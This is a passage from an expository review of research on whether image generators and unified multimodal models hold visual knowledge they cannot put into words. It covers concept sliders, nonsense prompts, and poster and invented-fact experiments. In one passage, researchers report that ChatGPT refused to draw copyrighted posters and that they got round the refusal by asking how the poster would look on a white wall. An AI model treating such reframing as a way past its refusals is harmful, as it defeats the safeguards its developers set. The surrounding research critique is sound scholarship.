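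Using a learned word in new prompts is better evidence, because the decoder could not use the same input to paint the teapot in oils. Given a learned word for a bowl, Gal and colleagues' generator put food in it. It also recoloured a Furby toy to suit an album cover while keeping the toy's head and crown. The new vectors must have represented objects with certain properties, since a code for the example pictures would not have been enough.

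Still, the generator may have been using only its general concept of a bowl, for which English has a word. Each vector started at an ordinary word, and a vector close to "bowl" would inherit the fact that bowls hold food. Evidence for an unnamed concept would have to involve what distinguishes this bowl from others, and the results there are less favourable. Vectors that stayed close to real words worked well in new prompts but missed the object's details, while those that moved further away captured more detail but worked badly in new prompts. In a test with one sculpture, using many more than five pictures moved the vector further from real words and made it harder to use in new prompts, but barely improved the likeness.

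This pattern suggests that the generator could already represent the general kind of object and that the optimisation supplied many of the details. Composition is therefore fairly strong evidence that the generator represents the features that make up an object, but weak evidence that it had a concept of that particular object. The generator also had difficulty putting two learned objects side by side. Gal and colleagues think this is because they trained each word on pictures of a single object, so we may learn little from it about the concepts themselves.

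One could separate the two contributions by rounding the numbers in the vector more and more coarsely until the likeness disappears. If 50 bits were enough to recover the teapot's pattern, most of the pattern must have come from the generator, but if recovering it took 5,000 bits, the vector could have supplied nearly all of it.

Another approach gives the generator no outside pictures. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) tried to get Marilyn Monroe's face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using her name or photographs. Fraser prompted the model with phrases such as "platinum blonde", "beauty mark" and "1950s Hollywood glamour", kept the pictures that looked most like her, trained a small adapter on them, and repeated the process. The share of pictures that came close to her likeness rose from 8% (9 of 111) in the first round to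 about 70% in the third, then fell to 53% in the fourth.

Picking 9 pictures out of 111 conveys at most about 42 bits, far too little to specify a face. Even counting the descriptive prompts, most of the detail must have come from the generator. But the face-recognition scores in this study compare the pictures with each other, so they measure consistency, not resemblance to Monroe. Someone could also prompt the generator with Monroe's name, so the experiment shows that people can reach content in a generator without naming it, but not that the generator holds content that has no name.

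### Controls learned from pairs of pictures

Some differences between pictures are easier to show than to describe. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) trains adapters, called sliders, from pairs of phrases, or from pairs of pictures when the difference is hard to put into words. Each slider changes a matrix of the generator's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \alpha BA$. The product $BA$ has low rank, which means it can change the weights in only a few independent ways, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

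Suppose $x^A$ shows a face with small eyes and $x^B$ shows the same face with large eyes. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_-}(x_t^A, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_+}(x_t^B, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_+$ is the generator with the adapter added, $\theta_-$ is the generator with it subtracted, and the prompt is empty. The adapter can't reduce both errors by learning the face, since the face is the same in both pictures. It has to learn what differs.

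In the training pairs, the area of the eyes grew by 184% on average. In new pictures, the slider increased it by 175% and textual inversion by 81%. The slider also changed the rest of the picture less, scoring 0.06 on a measure of perceptual difference, against 0.21 for textual inversion. Gandikota and colleagues explain that the older methods tend to memorise the people in the training pictures instead of learning the difference between the two pictures in each pair.

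But "eye size" is already a short and accurate name for this concept. Prompts don't give precise control over the amount. A person could write "make the eyes 2.75 times as large", and an illustrator would understand, even if the generator didn't produce eyes of that size.

Gandikota and colleagues also made sliders for facial features that they call indescribable. They started with StyleGAN, an older type of generator trained on faces, and found internal units that each changed one aspect of a face. They varied one unit at a time to produce pairs of pictures, then trained sliders for Stable Diffusion on the pairs. Yet they describe the three units they show as controlling cheekbone structure, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. These features are hard to specify exactly, and the labels probably don't capture everything that changes, but they show that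 "indescribable" is too strong a word.

Picture-based sliders are also weaker evidence than textual inversion about what the generator already represented, because training a slider changes the generator's effective weights. The StyleGAN sliders take their content from another model. Gandikota and colleagues report that the sliders work on varied pictures outside the training set, so the generator must have some general representation of faces for the adapter to build on, but it need not have separately represented each feature the sliders control.

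Their slider for repairing hands is better evidence of content that was already there. They trained it on the generator's own predictions for phrases such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and "poorly drawn hands", without any outside pictures. People judged the hands distorted in 62% of 150 ordinary pictures from SDXL, but in only 22% of 150 made with the slider. The generator could evidently draw better hands than it usually did. But the researchers found this ability by describing it in words, so it can't be an example of a concept without them.

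### Directions found without labels

Searching without outside pictures or descriptions would avoid both problems. Sparse autoencoders are one way to do this, and *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers another. It generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", changing only the starting noise. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns each picture into a vector. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

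For each direction $v_i$, they train a slider with the loss

$$L_i = 1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is how far the slider moves a picture's vector. If the direction is (1, 0) and the slider moves the vector by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero when the slider moves pictures only along its own direction.

They tested the method on artistic styles, using the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". They compared the results with a list of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate, which people had compiled through long manual search. Ten of the discovered directions matched the range of styles in this collection as well as 64 handmade Concept Sliders did. In another test, people compared a grid of pictures made with the discovered directions to one made with written prompts, and chose the more diverse grid. They chose the grid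 made with the directions in 73% of comparisons when the prompts used style names written by language models, but in only 54% when the prompts used real artists' names.

The generator therefore had a range of styles that the language models' lists did not bring out. The artists' names produced almost as much variety, so this isn't evidence that the styles have no names. A name like "Van Gogh" stands for a style that would otherwise take a long description, provided the generator has learned what the name refers to.

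SliderSpace very likely finds variation that was already in the generator, because it analyses pictures the generator made. It is less clear that each direction is a concept, because principal component analysis looks for the largest differences, and one direction could combine several unrelated features. The choice of encoder also matters. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so it may emphasise differences that people write about. Gandikota and colleagues got similar diversity with DINOv2, which learned without captions, so the method doesn't depend entirely on CLIP.

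After finding the directions for prompts such as "monster" and "car", the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of pictures and asked it to name what each slider changed. This step could be extended into a test for concepts without words. Several people and models could each describe a slider, and the researchers could use the descriptions as prompts to see whether they reproduce its effect. If the descriptions disagreed and none reproduced the effect, the slider's direction would be a good candidate. Researchers would also need to check that the direction wasn't an arbitrary mixture of features, perhaps by testing whether it has the same effect on other subjects. Sliders trained on "person" with a face-recognition encoder already do fairly well on this check, since they also worked on police officers, athletes and dogs.

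### Nonsense words with consistent pictures

Some image generators respond consistently to words that mean nothing to people. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The picture contained garbled text, which they used as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A nonsense sentence that combined the bird phrase with a longer string they associated with bugs sometimes produced birds eating bugs. They suggested that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary.

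Other researchers quickly challenged this. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reported that when Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the string for bugs, he got sea creatures and rocks. Daras and Dimakis had themselves reported that this string produced bugs only about half the time. IFLScience's *Text-To-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reported that Hilton accepted, however, that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time.

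Consistent pictures are also less surprising than they seem. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* notes that DALL-E 2 can't reply that it doesn't understand a prompt, so it always has to draw something. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* describes an informal check in which "wltlttf", a garbled string from an unrelated neural network, also produced a clear and identifiable set of pictures.

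The way the text encoder splits words into tokens may explain the bird string. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, notes that the string's first word, "Apoploe", shares tokens with the beginnings of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. The encoder may therefore place the string close to real words for birds. Daras and Dimakis had similarly guessed that the string's vector is close to the one for "bird". People outside OpenAI could not check this directly because they could only send prompts and look at the pictures.

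Even if the hidden vocabulary were real, it would not show that DALL-E 2 had concepts for which there are no words. Birds, bugs and vegetables already have names, and the strings would only be additional names for them.

Nonsense words that produce something unfamiliar would be more relevant. In a second study, Fraser built 200 of them from sound clusters that tend to carry certain associations in English, such as "sn-" in "snout" and "sniff". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they averaged 0.371 on a measure of how consistent each word's pictures were, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.209 for random strings. Three words, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", scored a perfect 1. Fraser interprets them as new visual concepts that come from the sounds alone. But the pictures for "crashax" and "broomix" may simply come from the words "crash" and "broom" inside them. "Snudgeoid" is more interesting,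 but its pictures could be both consistent and easy to describe. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe the pictures and checking whether the generator produces the same thing from their descriptions.

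## Can a model that draws and writes describe what it draws from memory?

A unified model can draw a film poster and also answer questions about it in text, so researchers can compare its drawing with its answers directly. Most things on a poster have ordinary names, so a lack of words doesn't explain mistakes like the one ChatGPT-5 made about Harry Potter's sword.

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Aerni and colleagues made this comparison in two ways. They tested ChatGPT-5 on famous posters that it had probably seen many times in training. They also trained two smaller models to draw invented people and abstract patterns, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from pictures and that no text had described it.

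### Nine posters from memory

The posters came from *The Matrix*, *Inception*, *The Dark Knight*, *Back to the Future*, the second Harry Potter film, two Star Wars films and two Lord of the Rings films. Films often have several posters, so the researchers asked for the US theatrical release poster and gave the year. If a film had more than one poster from that year, they also named the artist.

The researchers used the ChatGPT website on 22 August 2025. ChatGPT often refused to draw posters because of copyright, so they gave it a picture of a white wall and asked how the poster might look hanging there. In a separate conversation, with no picture, they asked for a detailed, accurate description of the same poster and told it not to mention anything that wasn't on the poster. They also checked that it had not searched the web.

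To grade a picture and a piece of writing on the same scale, they built a rubric for each poster, a list of requirements that any accurate copy or description should meet:

1. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic that accepts images, compared the drawing with the original poster and listed what was right, wrong, missing or invented. It then did the same for the description.
2. Claude merged the details from both lists into one set of requirements, for example that Harry should hold a sword. Anything invented in the drawing or the description became a negative requirement, for example that Professor Snape should not appear.
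3. Claude graded the drawing and the description against the whole list.
4. The researchers repeated the grading three times for each poster and corrected all the rubrics by hand.

They accepted small changes to the actors' faces, which they think result from OpenAI's privacy measures. They also ignored all text on a poster except the title, since taglines and credits vary between releases.

On average across the three gradings, the drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45%. The total counts for one grading, which covered 143 requirements, are as follows.

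| | Drawings | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 80 |
| Missing | 3 | 19 |
| Wrong detail | 3 | 24 |
| Invented content | 0 | 20 |

On the Harry Potter poster, the drawing met 16 of 17 requirements and the description met 10. The description added Snape, Dumbledore, Draco Malfoy and the phoenix Fawkes, so it failed all four requirements about what to leave out.

The row for invented content is partly circular. Aerni and colleagues could not list everything a model might invent, so their 21 negative requirements ruled out only inventions that Claude had already found in these drawings and descriptions. Nearly all of those inventions came from the descriptions, which were then almost certain to fail. The drawings contained no invented characters, but counting these failures makes the percentage gap between descriptions and drawings look larger. Without the negative requirements,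 the descriptions failed 35% of the rest and the drawings 5%.

Missing details are also hard to compare fairly, because a drawing has to fill the whole poster while a description can stop at any point. The prompt told the model not to focus on style, but the Harry Potter rubric required a green colour scheme, so a description that followed the prompt could lose a point. If we leave out missing details as well, 23% of the remaining details in the descriptions were wrong, compared with 3% in the drawings. The descriptions had more wrong details than the drawings for each of the nine posters. The gap is therefore smaller than the headline figures suggest, but it remains when omissions and inventions are excluded.

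The comparison also slightly favoured the drawings because, when ChatGPT produced several pictures, the researchers kept the one closest to the original, though they say the versions differed mainly in sharpness and colour. They repeated the grading but not the drawing and describing, so their error bars measure the grader's consistency rather than the variation in ChatGPT's answers. Still, the result went the same way on all nine posters, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

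### What the posters can't settle

Aerni and colleagues chose posters because people often see them but rarely describe them in detail. A web page about a film usually shows its title next to the poster without describing who stands where. The researchers also wanted detailed posters that models had memorised well. These choices are sensible for testing whether the gap exists, but they make the sevenfold difference in errors a poor estimate of its usual size. The difference might be much smaller for a painting that art historians have described many times.

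The evidence for the gap also comes from a single model. The paper's abstract refers to "leading frontier models", but Gemini and Grok could not reproduce the posters, so only ChatGPT-5 took the test. ChatGPT has changed since 2025, and its descriptions may have improved. Li and colleagues later found that newer models could draw much more than they could state in text, but that study used invented facts rather than famous pictures.

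The drawings show that the system contained the content and used it, but they don't show whether the part that writes text ever had it, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT-5's architecture. A language model may pass the request to a separate image generator. In *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a comparison of unified models, for example, GPT-4o writes a prompt for OpenAI's image model and then answers a question using the resulting picture. If ChatGPT-5 works similarly, the language model might write only "the poster of the second Harry Potter film", and the generator would add the sword. The wrong description would then be no more surprising than Qwen-Image's language model failing to describe something that only the diffusion network had learned.

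Aerni and colleagues argue that ChatGPT-5 probably represents text and images together, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages. This is weak evidence, since a separate generator could do the same if it received the previous picture each time. They add that even a separate generator would probably work from representations that could be turned into either text or images. That may be true, but those representations might identify the film without containing any details of its poster.

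ChatGPT's mistakes could also come from a general tendency to describe pictures it has never seen. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford study in which GPT-5 and other models described in detail images that nobody had supplied. Without the images, the models still reached 70 to 80% of their usual scores on image benchmarks. ChatGPT's poster descriptions look similar. The four characters it added to the Harry Potter poster are all in the film, and it named nine characters in its description of the poster for *The Return of the King*. Someone who knew the films but had never seen the posters might describe them in much the same way.

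The gap still needs explaining even if ChatGPT is guessing in this way, because a model that could recall the poster in text would not need to guess. ChatGPT may be unable to access the memory in text, or it may just write down what is typical before recalling anything specific. Researchers could test this by asking whether Dumbledore is on the poster, or by having the model choose between a correct description and a plausible false one. If ChatGPT usually answered correctly, the problem would be in how it writes open-ended descriptions, and calling the content inaccessible in text would be too strong.

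When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, its descriptions still contained far more wrong and invented details than its drawings. ChatGPT could not produce a picture while reasoning, so this tested only whether the instruction helped. The researchers ran this test a month later with a faster version of GPT-5 and a new rubric, so the results don't show exactly how much difference the instruction made.

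### Portraits of invented people

Aerni and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about ChatGPT's architecture by running controlled experiments on Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters, and Harmon, with 1.5 billion. Each has a central language model, called the backbone, and other parts that convert between images and vectors the backbone can process. Janus-Pro draws by predicting image tokens one at a time. Harmon starts with a blank set of image vectors and fills them in over several passes.

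The researchers trained only the backbone, so a model that learned to link a name with red hair had to store that link in the same parameters that produce its text. This makes a failure to describe the person more informative than it would be in a system with separate networks for drawing and writing.

They used another image generator to make 600 portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories, such as glasses, a headband or nothing. Some colours were unusual, such as red for eyes and blue for hair. Age, skin tone, face shape and other features varied at random, and each portrait got a random name, such as Halsey Welson. Since every combination appeared exactly once and the names were random, a model could not work out one of the four attributes from the others or from the name.

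The models learned to draw each portrait from the person's name alone. Janus-Pro went through the 600 portraits about 100 times. The researchers then asked each model to draw every person again and used a vision-language model to identify the four attributes in each drawing. For the text test, they gave only the name and asked a multiple-choice question about each attribute. Guessing scores about 20% on average.

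Both models' text scores were just above 20%, barely better than guessing, and their drawings were about three times as accurate. The drawings were therefore probably between 60% and 75% accurate, so the models must have drawn quite a few attributes wrongly, although Aerni and colleagues call the portraits accurate. Eye colour was harder for Janus-Pro than hair colour, probably because eyes take up so little of a portrait. The gap between drawing and text is still large, and it was measured with 7,200 questions per model over three separate training runs. The attributes a model drew well were not consistently the ones it described well.

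The text test was lenient because the list of options might help a model recall the answer and the researchers discarded unclear replies. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions clearly and got 20 of those right, it would score 25% instead of 20%.

The drawing test had another advantage because the models drew people from the same names they had seen as prompts in training, while the text questions were new to them. Unlike Li and colleagues, who added unrelated text questions to the training data, Aerni and colleagues gave the models no practice at answering. They checked whether the training had damaged the models' general ability to answer questions, using tinyMMLU, a short version of a standard knowledge test with four options per question. Janus-Pro's score rose from 45% before training on the faces to 47% after, and Harmon's rose from 43% to 46%. The models could therefore still answer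 multiple-choice questions, although the researchers discarded unclear answers on this test too.

### Invented words for shapes and colours

A model could draw the right portrait by storing one picture under each name. It might then have no separate record of Halsey Welson's hair colour. To answer a text question about her hair, the model would have to work out the colour from the stored picture, which is harder than looking up a fact.

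To test something closer to a concept, Aerni and colleagues made 840 simple images, each showing a shape in one corner of a patterned background. They gave an invented name to each of the seven shapes, four positions, six background colours and five patterns. A triangle, for example, was a "leamasifer". Each prompt consisted of the four invented words for an image, in varying order. They trained the models on 672 of the combinations and held out the other 168.

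Both models drew the unseen combinations accurately. To do this, they must have learned what each word contributes to an image and applied it in new combinations, rather than just storing a picture for each prompt.

In the text test, the models had to match each invented word to an ordinary one, for example by saying which of six colours "pectatinul" means. Neither model did well. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its drawings, but its text answers about position were right less often than the 25% expected from guessing. It did slightly better than guessing on shapes (about 23% right, compared with about 14%), even though shapes were not what it drew best.

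Aerni and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap varies with the type of concept. The text scores are too uncertain to support much of this, because the researchers asked only one question per invented word. Four positions and three training runs give 12 answers. Random guessing would get two or fewer of these right about 39% of the time, so a score below 25% doesn't mean that Janus-Pro did worse than guessing. For shapes, a score of 23% is about five correct out of 21. Random guessing would get three right on average, and five or more about one time in six.

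The main result doesn't have this weakness. If Janus-Pro could state positions as reliably as it drew them, it would almost never get as few as two out of 12 right. The experiment is good evidence that the models couldn't describe most of what they could draw, but it can't show whether they had partial knowledge of some concepts and none of others.

### Could they name the same things in a picture?

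Janus-Pro might also have answered poorly about position because it is bad at such questions in general, even with a picture in front of it. Its failure would then be weak evidence about memory. A simple control would be to show the trained model a picture with a star in the top left corner and ask where the star is, with the same four options. If it scored near 100%, that would show that it could see and name the position and had trouble only with recalling it. A score near 25%, which is chance, would mean that the memory test was unfair.

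Aerni and colleagues did not report this control for either experiment. Their closest check was on Harmon, which answered questions about a person's features better than chance when it was given a description partly in German. This shows that Harmon could choose the right English word for a feature it had read about, but not that it could do so for a feature it had seen. Harmon also gave a readable answer about as often when given only a name as when given the description, so incoherent replies did not cause its low scores on names.

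A similar check on the abstract images gave a less clear result. The researchers asked Harmon whether real words, such as "circle", and the invented words referred to a colour, a shape, a position or a pattern. Harmon produced fewer readable answers for the invented words, so its poor text scores on them may partly reflect confusion about unfamiliar strings. Janus-Pro, which had no such check, provides the better evidence in this experiment.

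A model that can draw something can't necessarily recognise it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which a model learned certain concepts only by generating pictures or only by interpreting them. Colour and shape did not transfer in either direction. For spatial relations and size, learning to interpret pictures helped the model draw them, but learning to draw helped little with interpretation. Janus-Pro and Harmon had presumably learned to recognise ordinary colours, shapes and positions before these experiments, so they might well have passed the missing control, but their skill at drawing is not a good reason to assume they would have.

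A lack of vocabulary does not plausibly explain ChatGPT-5's errors. Its description of the poster for *The Return of the King* mentions that Aragorn holds a sword, so it could have written the same about Harry. Claude could also name the posters' details when it saw them, which confirms that ordinary words were enough. The experiment would still have been stronger if the researchers had shown ChatGPT its own drawing in a new conversation and graded the description with the same rubric. Few errors would have shown that the problem was recall, while many would have suggested that ChatGPT also had trouble seeing or reporting the details.

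### How far the comparison with people goes

In people, aphasia is difficulty producing or understanding language. ChatGPT-5's poster descriptions were fluent and detailed, so "modal aphasia" is a loose comparison. The term refers to a failure in one kind of output that leaves the other intact.

Aerni and colleagues compare this with optic aphasia, a rare condition in which people can recognize an object by sight but can't name it while looking at it. Both cases involve a visual ability that works and a verbal one that fails. But someone with optic aphasia has the object in front of them, whereas the models had to answer from memory. The closest equivalent would be a model that draws a star correctly but can't name it in a picture, and the experiments did not test for that.

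The researchers also mention verbal overshadowing, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler described in 1990. They found that people who put a visual memory into words were later worse at recognising what they had seen. This suggests that healthy people also remember images and descriptions partly separately. But in verbal overshadowing, describing an image interferes with a visual memory that people could otherwise use. ChatGPT drew and described each poster in separate conversations, so one task could not have interfered with the other.

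The comparison is more useful for deciding what to test next. Psychologists look for double dissociations, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A. If only the first pattern appears, B might just be easier. In the poster test, one model drew posters well but described them badly, which could mean that describing posters from memory is harder. A model that described the posters correctly but couldn't draw them would make this explanation less likely. Gemini and Grok were obvious candidates, but Aerni and colleagues do not report how well those models described the posters.

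## Does what a model learns by drawing reach its text?

Aerni and colleagues trained two models on pictures of invented people and patterns, and the models could state little of what they had learned to draw. Their experiments leave open whether the same is true of other kinds of fact and whether extra training would help. Li and colleagues, who ran the jersey study, investigated both questions with a method they call Knowledge Transfer Probing.

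### Seven kinds of invented fact

Each fact consists of a thing, an attribute and a value. For example, the number on Arvenbrock's jersey is 10. A language model generated 50 facts of each of seven kinds, all set in a fictional "MagicWorld" so that the models' earlier training would not help. An image generator then drew a base picture for each fact and 25 edited versions in different settings. A vision-language model removed faulty pictures, leaving 8,552.

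The captions name the thing and describe the scene but leave out the value. One caption for Lomarra's badge mentions its wine-red enamel, its gold border and the potted succulent beside it, but not its triangular shape. A language model checked that neither the captions nor the names revealed the values.

Li and colleagues trained three unified models to draw these pictures from their captions. BAGEL has separate branches for understanding and generating images. SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels, without a separately trained image encoder. GLM-Omni, an in-house model, predicts images as a series of tokens.

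They then measured two things. *Visual accessibility* is the share of facts a model draws correctly when given one of its training captions. *Textual accessibility* is the share of the same facts it states correctly when asked in text, with no image shown and no chance to draw one. The difference between them is the accessibility gap:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{vis}} - A_{\text{text}}$$

If a model draws 30 of 50 badges correctly and states the shape of 10 correctly, the gap is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. Each pair in the table gives the percentage drawn correctly, then the percentage stated correctly.

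| Kind of fact | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7 | 20 / 14 | 70 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| Number of items in a collection | 25.0 | 42 / 14 | 46 / 24 | 34 / 32 |
| Jersey number | 0.0 | 4 / 0 | 72 / 2 | 88 / 0 |
| Shape of a badge | 20.0 | 58 / 10 | 88 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Larger of two countries on a map | 50.0 | 60 / 24 | 24 / 40 | 98 / 68 |
| Stripes on a flag | 0.0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
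| Title of a book | 0.0 | 36 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Average | 16.0 | 31.4 / 8.9 | 54.0 / 14.6 | 61.1 / 20.0 |

All three models drew far more than they could state, but the average gaps are hard to interpret because a drawing can be right by luck. A badge has to have some shape, so a model that had learned nothing could draw the right one about a fifth of the time. BAGEL's 20% for font colours is therefore probably no better than chance, and SenseNova-U1's 34% for counting is not much better. In these cases, a small gap may mean that the model learned nothing, rather than that it could state what it had learned.

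The grading rules also differ between the two tests. A drawn book title could have up to three wrong letters, depending on its length, and still count as correct, while a written title had to match exactly apart from capitals and punctuation. This could explain some of SenseNova-U1's 78-point gap on titles. On maps, the rules were stricter for drawings, since a correct map needed both country names as well as the right sizes. That may be why GLM-Omni seems to state more of these facts than it can draw.

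The clearest evidence comes from jersey numbers and badge shapes. Jersey numbers had to match exactly in both tests, so guessing would almost never get them right. GLM-Omni drew 88% of badge shapes correctly and SenseNova-U1 drew 98%, but both scored exactly at chance when stating the shapes in words.

### Was there any direct transfer?

Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passed directly from drawing to text, with no training on questions about these facts. Their main example is that SenseNova-U1 scored 68% when asked which of two countries is larger.

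That is 34 correct answers out of 50. Someone tossing a coin would get 34 or more right with probability

$$\sum_{k=34}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.5^{50} \approx 0.008$$

The researchers tested three models on seven kinds of fact. With 21 comparisons, an unusually high score is more likely to occur by chance than with one, so SenseNova-U1's 68% is not convincing. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0024. SenseNova-U1 would have needed 36 correct answers, or 72%, to meet it. Guessing almost never succeeds on jersey numbers, flags or titles, so arguably only the other 12 comparisons could produce a lucky score. The threshold would then be 0.0042, and 68% would still fall short.

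Combining all seven kinds of question gives the claim more support. SenseNova-U1 answered 70 of 350 questions correctly, where guessing would give about 56. Guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, which is still fairly unusual after allowing for three models having been tested. However, nine of the 14 extra correct answers come from the map questions.

These calculations also assume that a model without the knowledge answers at random, which is doubtful because BAGEL answered 12 of the 50 map questions correctly. Li and colleagues balanced the correct answers only approximately, so a bias such as a preference for the country named first could lower one model's score and raise another's. A better baseline would be the same model's score on the same questions before it saw any of the pictures, but Li and colleagues compare their results only with random guessing.

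The evidence for direct transfer is weak because it depends on one model and mostly on one kind of question. The other two models scored below the average expected from guessing overall.

### Teaching the answers for half the facts

A model could fail these questions because its text side has no access to what it learned by drawing, or because it has never practised using that knowledge in an answer. To test whether practice helps, Li and colleagues used a method they call *textual alignment*. They split the entities of each kind into two halves, then wrote ten questions and answers for each entity in one half and added these to the training data. They then asked about the other half, whose values still appeared only in pictures.

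*Interleaved alignment* also added examples that combine drawing and writing in one response. The question ends with a request to think with images, and the model answers by drawing the thing, describing what the picture shows and then giving the value. The final test was still text only.

| Questions answered correctly | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
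| Textual alignment | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Interleaved alignment | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| Interleaved alignment, drawing before answering | 20.6% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

The scores in the top row, for training on pictures alone, must cover all 50 entities of each kind, because BAGEL's 14% for colour is seven correct answers out of 50 but would be three and a half out of 25. The aligned scores cover only the 25 entities that had no written answers. If those entities happened to be easier, some of the improvement would not be due to the extra training.

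This can't explain the biggest improvements. After seeing only pictures, SenseNova-U1 correctly stated the shapes of 10 of the 50 badges. Even if all 10 were in the tested half, it would have scored 40% there before textual alignment, compared with 68% afterwards. GLM-Omni stated none of the 50 flags correctly before alignment, but 40% of the tested half after interleaved alignment.

These results are much better evidence of transfer than the original 68% on maps. Guessing among five shapes would get 17 of 25 right less than once in a million tries. SenseNova-U1 also got all 25 map questions right after textual alignment. The written answers concerned other badges and other countries, so the model must have learned the values from the pictures, unless something in the questions revealed them.

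Such a clue is possible because a language model invented the names and values together. It might have given sharp-sounding names to star-shaped badges, for instance, and the models could have learned that pattern from the practice questions. But BAGEL and GLM-Omni trained on the same questions, and after textual alignment they scored only 24% and 12% on shapes. If models could work out the shapes from the names, these two would probably have improved too. Training a model on the written questions without the pictures would test this directly, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

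BAGEL's improvement is less informative. Its average rose from 8.9% to 17.1%, but guessing scores 16.0%, so it may have learned from practice only to give sensible answers. All three models also scored 0% on jersey numbers and book titles under both kinds of alignment. They could answer most of these questions in the half with written answers, but this did not help them with the other half.

One possible reason is that numbers and titles require more information. Choosing between two countries takes one bit and choosing among five shapes takes about 2.3, but choosing one of 100 jersey numbers takes about 6.6. A weak memory might be enough to choose "triangle" from a short list but not to produce "31". Giving the models a choice of five jersey numbers would test this.

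Li and colleagues report that interleaved alignment did better than textual alignment in all three models. However, it raised BAGEL's total only from 27 to 30 correct answers out of 175, and SenseNova-U1's from 49 to 50. GLM-Omni was the only model that clearly benefited, rising from 22 to 47, with most of the gain coming from badge shapes and flags.

GLM-Omni's improvement could have come from the extra written descriptions in the interleaved examples. To check this, the researchers repeated the training with the same examples but did not train the model to produce their images. Its score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.6% it had reached with textual alignment. Interleaved examples made up only 0.5% of GLM-Omni's training data, so this change hardly reduced its total practice at drawing. The improvement seems to have come from learning to draw as part of answering a question. The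 researchers report this experiment only for GLM-Omni, so the result may not apply to other models.

After interleaved alignment, SenseNova-U1 stated 44% of the facts it drew correctly and 8% of those it drew wrongly. This suggests a strong link between drawing a fact and stating it, although the gap could come from differences between the kinds of fact. SenseNova-U1 was good at both drawing and stating badge shapes, and bad at both with flags. Combining badges and flags would therefore produce a gap even if, among badges alone, the model was no more likely to state the shapes it drew correctly. Comparing facts of the same kind would avoid this problem.

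### Drawing before answering

In a separate test, Li and colleagues let the models with interleaved alignment draw a picture before answering. GLM-Omni's average rose from 26.9% to 41.1%, and the other two models improved by less. On jersey numbers, all three scored 0% when they answered directly in text. Drawing first raised the scores to 4% for BAGEL, 36% for GLM-Omni and 20% for SenseNova-U1.

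In one example, the researchers asked SenseNova-U1 for the number on Dulmark's jersey, which is 31. Without drawing, it described the jersey as having the player's name across the shoulders and a large white number in the middle, and gave the number as 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture showed 31, and it read the number from the picture.

SenseNova-U1 could read at least some of the jersey numbers it drew, so its failure to state them from memory was not purely a failure to read them. This helps rule out a possibility that Aerni and colleagues' experiments left open, that a model might be unable to name something even when looking at it.

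Drawing first helps much less than it would if the models drew as well as before and read their drawings accurately. After training on pictures alone, SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of jersey numbers correctly but answered only 20% of the questions correctly when it drew first. It may draw less accurately in the middle of an answer, misread its drawings or ignore them. Li and colleagues don't report how often the intermediate pictures were correct, so it is unclear which of these matters most. Accuracy on book titles stayed at 0% for all three models.

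Answering correctly after drawing also doesn't show that the model's text side has gained access to the knowledge. A person who can't say how many windows their house has might sketch the front and count them, but they still couldn't have answered without drawing or imagining the house. This may not matter in practice if the model has time to draw and the drawing is right.

### Recognising a concept learned by drawing

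The invented facts joined new names to concepts the models had already learned. For example, the models only had to learn that Lomarra's badge was a triangle. A harder test is whether a model that has learned a new concept by drawing can recognise it in a picture.

Han and colleagues tested this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Because they controlled every object in every scene, they could remove one concept, such as yellow, from one kind of training and leave the rest unchanged. They ran four versions of the training:

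1. The model meets yellow in both drawing and understanding, where understanding means writing captions and answering questions about pictures.
2. It meets yellow only in drawing.
3. It meets yellow only in understanding.
4. It never meets yellow.

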